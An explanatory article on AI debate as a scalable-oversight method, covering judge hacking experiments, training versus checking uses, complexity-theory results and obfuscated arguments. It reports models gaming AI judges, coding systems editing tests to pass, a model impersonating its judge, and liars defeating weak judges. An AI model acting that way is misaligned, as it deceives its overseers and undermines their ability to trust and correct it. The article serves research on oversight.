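# The roles of AI debate in training and deployment: reward signal, output check and problem solving

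## What AI debate is and the three jobs it can be given

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over a question, or over an answer that one of them has proposed, and a judge decides which one wins. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer assess without help. Researchers have since found two other uses for it: checking a finished system's output and getting better answers to hard questions.

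### Why judges need help

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by scoring its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates an output, a scoring process gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. A program can compute the reward for an arithmetic problem with a known answer, but a summary, a research plan or a piece of advice requires judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person provides that judgment. The model gets better at producing whatever the person approves of, which is useful only if the person can tell good work from bad.

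People often cannot give accurate feedback on a model's work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticise code and then ran them on ChatGPT's training data, where they found hundreds of errors in answers that raters had marked as flawless. The critics also reported some bugs that did not exist. Length is another obstacle. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in a Google DeepMind blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which nobody can read fast enough to supply rewards. The general problem of how a weaker overseer can give accurate feedback to a stronger system is called scalable oversight.

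Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help the judge needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up an object with a robot's gripper. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group, a person would miss an answer's flaws until somebody pointed them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, so somebody has to be able to point that out too, and so on. Continuing this exchange of objections to its end produces a debate.

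### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximise its chance of winning.

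Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before remembering the passport, and about Alaska before hearing of the expedited service. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. A debater who leaves that line loses. For example, if Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

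Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice shown a move by AlphaZero, a far stronger player, cannot tell whether the move is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask for the reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score can be counted. Whether the first move is good depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is much too large to show anyone, but a single path chosen by two strong players is evidence about the rest. The comparison makes debate look better than it is in one respect, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while a debate is decided by a fallible judge.

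Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. They present the claim as an empirical one, and it could hold for only some questions and judges.

One reason to expect that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least sometimes, is that a liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tried an informal version of debate with people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge sees nothing, and each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who is claiming a dog, has to explain the green some other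 way, for example as a blade of grass. The honest debater can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. Eventually the liar runs out of explanations, and revealing one pixel settles the question. Players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie.

The one measured experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels. When the six pixels were picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns picking them, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. In that version, the liar had to name a digit at the start (step 2 of the game). Without that requirement, the liar could win through any mistake the judge made, and the honest program won on only 74.4%. This is weak evidence about arguments in English,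 because the programs could not misreport a pixel and their advantage over the judge came from seeing more of the image, not from reasoning.

Irving and colleagues also list ways the claim could fail. The judge may already believe the lie and discount evidence against it. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. Others require concepts that the judge does not have. A theorem shows that ideal debate can settle every question in the complexity class PSPACE, but it does not address these problems because it assumes that the judge gets the last step right.

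### AI judges and judge hacking

The 2018 proposal uses a human judge but already anticipates training models to predict that person's verdicts, because human time is expensive. Much recent work uses a language model as the judge instead. When an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the goal as approximating human evaluation at much lower cost, with the drawback that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort what the model learns. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to supply the rewards for the next, which would usually mean that the judge is weaker than the model it judges.

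A model in training can raise its reward by being right more often or by finding behavior that the scoring process wrongly rewards. Researchers call the second reward hacking. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of coding systems that edit test cases so that the tests always pass. Judge hacking is reward hacking in which the scorer is a judge and the model wins approval through the judge's errors. It requires no intention to deceive, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

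Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with rewards from AI judges that did not see the reference answers. One problem asks for the total number of pictures drawn when Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The correct total is 41, but the solution reads fluently and the judge accepted it. During training with a different judge, which had three billion parameters, the share of the smallest model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a one-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy was 2%.

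More capable models can manipulate a judge more openly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, describes a model that learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge and to write in an authoritative tone. Reward hacking remains a problem for developers. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few model generations, but does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

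Debate is meant to help the judge by providing a second source of information. In most recent experiments, only one debater, the proposer, gives an answer. The other, the critic, attacks or assesses it. If the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, training pushes it to find errors and point them out, but may also push it to mislead the judge into rejecting correct answers.

Experimenters test whether the critic contributes anything by comparing debate with a setup that has no critic. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison and called the setup consultancy. One side argues for its answer to the judge, who may ask questions, and nobody argues back. Beating consultancy is stronger evidence for the critic's value with some versions of consultancy than with others. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel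 and colleagues (2024) assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and thought this probably made consultancy easy to beat. They also tried open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used open consultancy as their main baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* because its only handicap is the lack of a critic.

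### One critique, three uses

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The change added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to review by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a routine in which separate instances of Claude received only the new code, without the reasoning behind it, and had to find reasons why it would not work.

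One piece of code closed a communication channel by passing it to a library that finishes closing it a moment later. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewing instance found that Rust would free the channel's memory immediately and the library would then free it again. Errors of this kind crash programs, and changing one line fixed this one.

A developer could use that critique to train a model, check its outputs or solve problems. The three jobs differ in what the developer keeps after the debate.

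When debate is used in training, success means that the proposer model gives better first answers when it works alone. A judge reads the proposer's code and the critic's critique and decides whether the code is right. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 work, the judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the proposer, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. When the critic exposes a memory error, the proposer loses votes, and over many episodes it should learn to write fewer such errors. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton deploy the model with no critic or rebuttal. They mostly don't mind what the critic says in training, even if it lies, as long as the proposer's first answer improves. The judge's accuracy matters as a means to that improvement, but some errors do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues observe that wrongly accepting an answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning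 is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward.

The 2018 proposal intended debate as a training signal. Irving and colleagues call alignment, the task of bringing a system's behaviour into line with human goals, a training-time problem, and say of their five steps that "at test time it suffices to stop after step 2." The traveller would therefore hear the answer, "Alaska", without the debate about passports. Many readers nonetheless think of debate as something models do while answering a question. This is an easy mistake to make because the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, like earlier ones, ran debates between models without training them and used the judge's accuracy as a proxy for the value of the training signal. Google DeepMind has since trained models on debates directly, which reduced judge hacking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated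 AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production.

When debate is used for checking, the developer keeps the verdict and uses it to decide whether code that has already been written goes into Bun. The model that wrote the code is not changed. The critique about freed memory is a reason to block the change. Success means fewer wrong acceptances (broken code that gets in) and fewer wrong rejections (sound code that stays out). The two are best counted separately, because if 20 changes in 1,000 contain a serious bug, a judge who accepts everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the bugs. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) set a target for each error when a person reviews one model's claim. The person should accept a false claim with probability at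 most δ, and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. These targets conflict, because every extra check is another chance to catch a false claim and another chance for a true one to fail by accident. As Zhang and colleagues remark, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and a debate would add an opponent.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly distinguishes teaching a model to compute something people cannot from checking that a trained model does compute it. A judge that is good enough for checking can still fail in training, because training pushes the model toward wrong answers that the judge accepts. Wang's three-billion-parameter judge accepted about 27% of the smallest model's wrong answers at the start of training and 86% late in training. The judge stayed the same throughout, so the increase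 came from changes in the answers.

In problem solving, the developer keeps the final answer. The critique goes back to the author or to another instance, which then repairs the code. Sumner assigned an instance of Claude to apply the reviewers' suggestions, and no judge declared a winner. Much of the work on multi-agent debate, in which several models exchange and revise answers to reach a single one, has the same purpose. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) is an early example. Debate succeeds in this role if it beats other uses of the same computing budget. The tokens that Sumner's reviewers used could have gone to a second independent translation of each file or to more tests, so a caught bug does not show that review was the better use of them.

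A developer can give the same system more than one of these jobs, and training can continue after deployment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a case where an AI company uses a model for its own research and keeps training it by debate so that it doesn't become less honest as its tasks change. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training models on debates first, then occasionally running a full debate during deployment to catch bad behaviour. Training comes first because two models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

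## What a debate can settle when the debaters have unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. In the theorem, the judge is a fast, simple program instead of a human, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can watch them argue and reach the right answer to a question it could not feasibly answer alone.

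### P, NP, the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer within some limit. The limit depends on n, the length of the question in bits. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually treat such programs as fast and programs that need about 2ⁿ steps as too slow to be practical. At n = 100, n³ is one million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

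P contains the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer. "Is this number prime?" is one of them.

NP contains the questions whose yes answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. One example, from the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given the 300 names, a program needs to look up only 44,850 pairs. Without the names, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every possible group. When Fortnow wrote, on 3 December 2026, nobody had proved whether every question in NP is also in P.

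Other questions don't seem to have short proofs. To show that Alaska is the best vacation destination, Alice would have to compare it with every alternative. The claim has the form "there is a destination x such that, for every destination y, x is at least as good as y." Logicians call "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀) quantifiers. The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternating quantifiers they need before a polynomial-time check. NP is on the first level, with a single "there is", and questions like the vacation one are on the second.

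PSPACE limits memory instead of time. A program may run for 2ⁿ steps as long as it never stores more than a polynomial number of bits at once, and it can reuse the same memory repeatedly. For example, it can count the primes among all n-bit numbers by checking them one at a time, keeping only the current number and a running total. PSPACE contains P, NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues' other examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps if a short description captures its state.

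### Each statement adds a quantifier

Let H be the polynomial-time program that stands in for the judge. It reads the question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. The proposer argues for yes and the critic argues for no.

| Statements in the debate | The proposer can win exactly when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | second level of the hierarchy |
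| k (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | level k of the hierarchy |
| polynomial in the length of q | the same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE |

With no statements, the judge answers alone. With one, the proposer can supply a proof, such as the 300 names. With two, the critic sees the proposer's statement x and chooses the most damaging reply y, so the proposer wins only if x survives every possible reply. If the judge can rank any two vacation destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one. Alice has to open with it, because otherwise Bob names a better one and wins. If the judge might overlook an expired passport, the debaters need more statements to point it out.

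Irving and colleagues match the top rows to training methods. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates the judge's answers, corresponds to P, because the model learns little beyond what the judge could already answer. Reinforcement learning with one model corresponds to NP, because the judge only has to recognise success, as with the robot's backflip.

Their theorem covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

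The proof cites a textbook result that every PSPACE question can take the form in the last row. That result can itself be explained as a debate. A program that answers the question using S bits of memory has about 2ˢ possible configurations, where a configuration is the full contents of its memory at one moment. The program cannot repeat a configuration without looping forever, so it finishes within about 2ˢ steps. The proposer claims that the program gets from its starting configuration to "yes" within that many steps, and the debate proceeds as follows.

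1. The proposer states the configuration at the halfway point.
2. The critic says which half of the run is wrong.
3. The debaters repeat this on the disputed half until it is one step long.
4. The judge checks that step.

Each round cuts the disputed stretch in half, so about S rounds are enough, and S is polynomial in n. If the original claim is true, the proposer can state the true midpoint every time, and both halves will be correct. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the proposer gives, and the critic picks that half. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents this as a protocol in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the running time, so a run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

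Complexity theorists had proved the core mathematical result decades earlier. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with showing that debates of k turns correspond to level k of the polynomial hierarchy. It credits Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), building on a 1976 paper by two of them, with showing that debates of polynomially many turns correspond to PSPACE. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to treat the judge as a human supervisor and the debaters as models in training.

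### Counting primes by halving

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 32. The right answer is 11, but the proposer says 12. In each round, the proposer splits its count between the two halves of the disputed range, and the critic picks a half whose count is wrong.

| Disputed range | Claimed primes | Proposer's split | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 16–31 |
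| 16–31 | 6 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 26 is not prime, 27 is | 27 |

The judge finds that 27 is 3 × 9, and the proposer loses. The two counts in each row have to add up to the count under dispute, so the proposer can move the extra prime around but can't get rid of it. If the proposer had said 11 and given true counts throughout, the critic would have had no winning choice.

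A debate over how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds. The judge does one addition per round and tests a single number at the end. The best algorithm known in 2018 for counting the primes below 2ⁿ needed roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. The judge never learns why the count is right, and sees evidence about only the successively smaller ranges that led to the tested number.

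Irving and colleagues think many long arguments could be shortened in the same way. If an argument seems to need a hundred steps in order, a debater can start by stating the conclusion of the first fifty, and the debaters then choose which half to discuss. The simulation version works only if the process is deterministic, meaning that each state determines the next.

### Cross-examination

Halving requires the proposer to state the midpoint in full. This works for a count of primes, which is short, but the state of a large computation may be too long for the judge to read. Plain debate cannot get around this limit, because a program with enough memory for one transcript can work out who wins by playing through every possible debate, backtracking as it goes. Plain debate can therefore settle only problems in PSPACE.

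*Writeup*, a 2020 account of research at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a similar problem with human debaters. In one physics puzzle, a block of ice with a large air bubble inside floats in water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, which left little room to define the terms.

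Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know what came later in the debate, so it can't fit its answer to the latest attack. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air and then attacks the step that the answer makes false. If copies contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge. Barnes and colleagues reported that this seemed to help in practice. People can't be copied, so human debaters need substitute rules, such as teams of two in which one partner waits outside the room.

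In the idealised model, cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP. A yes answer to a question in NEXP has a proof that a program can check, as in NP, but the proof may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map of 2ⁿ countries so that no two neighbours match, when a short program determines which countries share a border. The proof is a list of 2ⁿ colours, which is too long for any judge to read.

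The proposer claims that the map has a valid colouring, in which no two neighbouring countries share a colour, but does not write it down. The critic asks one copy of the proposer for the colour of one country, asks another copy for the colour of a neighbouring country, and shows the judge both answers. If no valid colouring exists, any colouring the copies agree on gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and a critic with unlimited computing power can find that pair. If the copies haven't agreed on a colouring, the critic can ask several of them about the same country until two disagree. Barnes and colleagues apply the same idea to a computer whose memory is too large to describe. The critic asks copies for single bits of the memory at chosen moments, which makes halving possible again.

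Complexity theorists already knew that private questioning makes such contests more powerful. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian (1997) showed that a referee exchanging polynomially many private messages with two opposing players can settle every question in EXP, the class of questions a program can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. If each player gets only one turn and both move at once, the game can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

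Barnes and colleagues think debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, because each debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates cannot coordinate in secret and lose if they play different moves. A theorem about optimal play is less reassuring if training has no stable pair of strategies to converge on.

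### How much the judge has to read

The PSPACE theorem allows the transcript to be polynomially long, which could still mean billions of words. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the transcript the judge needs to read.

Two debaters disagree about the value of a yes-or-no function f on an n-bit input. One argues that the output is 0 and the other that it is 1. They take turns writing a transcript, and then the judge reads bits one at a time from the input or the transcript, choosing each after seeing the last. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number ℓ for which some protocol lets the honest debater always force the right verdict while the judge reads at most ℓ bits, however long the transcript is.

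The main bound concerns Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A circuit can carry out any fixed computation on inputs of a given length. If a circuit with s gates computes a function f, the debate query complexity of f is at most log₂(s) + 3. The proof uses another form of cross-examination, in which the proposer commits to a whole computation by writing it out.

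1. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, which takes s bits.
2. The critic writes the number of one gate, which takes log₂(s) bits.
3. The judge reads that number, then the claimed output of the gate (one bit) and its two inputs (two bits).
4. The proposer loses if the gate's output does not follow from its inputs, or if the critic chose the final gate and its claimed output is 1. Otherwise the proposer wins.

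If the true output is 0, an honest proposer writes correct values and the critic has nothing to point to. If the true output is 1, the critic can always point to either a 1 at the final gate or a gate with a wrong value, because computing every gate correctly from the inputs would give a 1 at the end.

For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates (about a million), the critic's message is 20 bits long, and doubling the number of gates adds one bit to it. The judge reads at most 23 bits for the original circuit.

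Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a debate in which the debaters work down the circuit one gate at a time. At an AND gate that supposedly outputs 0, the proposer points to an input that it says is 0. At an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, the critic points to an input that it says is 1. When they reach an input bit, the judge looks at it. The judge also has to read every choice along the way, so the number of bits it reads is the depth of the circuit plus one. If the 2²⁰ gates form a circuit 1,024 layers deep, the judge reads 1,025 bits instead of 23. The judge can read only 23 bits in the other debate because the proposer writes out a million bits, most of which the judge never reads.

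The same method can shorten other debates, because the judge's decision procedure is a computation. After the original debate, the proposer writes out every gate of the judge's circuit as it runs on the transcript. The critic points to one gate, and the judge checks only that gate. If the judge runs in polynomial time, its circuit has at most about nᶜ gates for some constant c, so the judge reads about c·log₂(n) + 3 bits. Every PSPACE question therefore has a debate in which the judge reads only O(log n) bits.

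The converse also holds if PSPACE is extended to PSPACE/poly, which adds an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The class of functions with debate query complexity O(log n) is exactly PSPACE/poly. A judge who reads at most a·log₂(n) bits has fewer than nᵃ places where it might look, so a table of polynomial size can list what the judge does in every case. This table serves as the advice. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read, so the transcript is polynomially long too. The result is an ordinary polynomial-time debate with advice, which places the function in PSPACE/poly.

 

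The number of bits the judge must read also has a lower bound. If each of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must read each one in at least one possible debate. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits per debate can read fewer than 2^ℓ different bits across all possible debates, so 2^ℓ must exceed n, and ℓ must exceed log₂(n). Letting the judge choose at random barely lowers the bound, since a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 bits. Much stronger lower bounds would be hard to prove, because a proof that some function in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates. As of February 2026, the best bound for an explicit function was about 5n gates.

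Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower bound, log₂ of a million. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n³ gates for an n-bit input, the proof guarantees that 63 queries are enough. That is still tiny compared with the input, but it grows with the complexity of the judging.

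In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a judge who picks bits at random can settle every PSPACE question by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is. This older result looks better than the newer one, but the two are compatible because Condon and colleagues let the judge read the whole question without counting those bits, and accept a fixed chance of error.

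### What the theorems assume

The debate about primes below 2¹⁰⁰ assumes all-powerful debaters. In the first round, the critic has to know which of two counts is wrong, and each covers 2⁹⁹ numbers. A critic who can't work this out has to guess. A dishonest debater can exploit this weakness with obfuscated arguments. Doubly-efficient debate is meant to reduce the computation that an honest debater needs.

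**Optimal play.** If the critic had disputed the range 0–15 in the example, the lying proposer would have won, because that range does contain six primes. According to *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post comparing several methods of supervising AI, the theorem gives the judge a reason to trust the answer if the model plays optimally, but no way to verify it independently.

**The judge must be right about every step the debaters could show.** Suppose the true count of primes is 11, but the judge wrongly believes that 27 is prime. A proposer who claims 12 primes can place the extra one at 27 and win. If the proposer instead gives the correct count, a critic can steer the debate to 27 and win. Because the debaters choose which step the judge sees, a single mistake among 2ⁿ numbers can reverse the verdict.

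The short debates also require a precise description of the judge, because the proposer has to write out the judge's computation gate by gate. Nobody has such a description of a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a large language model judge would have to read if the debaters could not use its workings.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* went further, arguing that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and optimal debaters would have to, then nobody can build optimal debaters, and proofs about them do not show that real ones are safe. Another commenter replied that results about the ideal case are still informative, as they are for other learning algorithms, and that complexity classes describe human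 limits poorly. A person can solve small instances of a puzzle that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

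## What changes when the debaters have limited computing power

A critic that cannot work out which half of a range holds the false count has to guess, and over 100 rounds of halving it will almost certainly guess wrong at least once. The contest can still favor the liar when both debaters have limited computing power, because constructing a false argument can take far less work than finding the false step in it.

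### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe this problem in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics puzzles before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question. The team already had ways to counter several dishonest tactics. Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues had introduced earlier, stopped debaters from shifting their definitions. A fixed format, in which each debater lists claims and the debate then moves to one of them, made it harder to dodge questions. But a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, and the team had no fix for this. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument an obfuscated argument.

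Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater knows the answer is yes from running a primality test, a fast program that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. The liar picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which. A debater who could would be able to find a factor by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges, and nobody knows how to factor RSA-2048.

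The honest debater therefore knows there is a flaw but can't point to it. Offering a proof that the primality test works doesn't settle the matter, because the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also contains a mistake somewhere. The two arguments look much the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If the judge accepts long arguments whenever the checked steps hold up, the false argument will be accepted too, while a stricter standard will reject true ones.

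Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would be a problem, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a flaw in the primality proof is informative in a way that failing to find a factor is not. They found no similar way to expose the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates. In their examples about the floating iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, the only way to find the errors seemed to be to check every step. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

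A version in formal logic shows how little the liar needs to know. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks an unrelated claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues for both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is "if A, then F", and otherwise it is A. The liar then splits each of the two claims in the same way, using new claims that are also 50% likely. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and the liar knows no better than anyone else which one. In the physics version, which is looser, the liar looks for a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that has about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong.

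Barnes and Christiano report no success rate for the tactic, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their examples show that skilled people can construct such arguments about physics, but not how common the problem would be with trained models. A reader suggested debating whether an argument looks obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, and such a hunch is hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

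Obfuscation needs only a problem that neither debater can feasibly solve. It does not seem to depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, because a problem can take less than exponential time and still be infeasible. For example, the best known factoring methods take less than exponential time but are far too slow to factor RSA-2048. The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues does not rely on the hypothesis either.

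Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope of reaching PSPACE had been too optimistic. If the honest debater runs in polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. This class is like NP, except that the program checking the proof may make random choices and has a small chance of error. The debaters must therefore be able to write out the whole argument. Experts often can't do this in terms a layperson could check, even when they have good reason to be 90% confident in the answer.

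When the debaters have limited computing power, a judge could still trust two kinds of argument. Some are short enough for the debaters to find a flaw even if there is only one. Others are robust, meaning that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong, so if it is wrong, checking a few steps at random has a fair chance of finding an error. Doubly-efficient debate relies on short arguments, while prover-estimator debate and a protocol from October 2026 rely on robust ones.

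### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a debate doubly efficient when the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge does much less work than the debater. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with T steps. The computation can be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box whose answers count as correct.

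The black box is the reason for having two debaters. Complexity theorists have methods that let a weak judge check the claims of a single untrusted prover, but their main theorems fail when the computation consults a black box. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) make single-prover methods work in special cases, for example when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers were corrupted.

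If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is cross-examination with human judgments among the steps. The proposer writes out the whole computation, the critic names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one human judgment. The new part is counting the debaters' work. An honest critic can find a false step by running the computation and looking for a place where the proposer's version doesn't follow from what came before. This takes on the order of T log T operations, about as much as doing the task honestly. Obfuscated arguments don't help a liar here because the critic can check everything the proposer writes, so the honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

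#### When people disagree

Human judgments vary. If three quarters of people would call a study flawed, two honest runs of the same computation can produce different transcripts, so a mismatch does not prove dishonesty. In the version for random judgments, the proposer therefore commits to probabilities. Each of the T rounds produces one bit of the transcript.

1. The proposer states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that matter for it.
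2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using a copy that cannot see the rest of the debate. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The result is random as long as one of them is honest.
3. The proposer writes 1 if the result is no greater than the stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic may stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. The judge then collects many human answers to that one question. The proposer wins if the share of 1s is close enough to the stated probability, and loses otherwise.

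If the critic never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions say to leave out studies with clear flaws. The proposer excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. The critic stops the debate there. The judge then asks human raters whether the study is flawed, and nobody has to read the rest of the review.

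The amount of human judgment depends on a number K, called the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the judgments. If the probability of every judgment changes by at most ε, the probability that the computation outputs yes changes by at most Kε.

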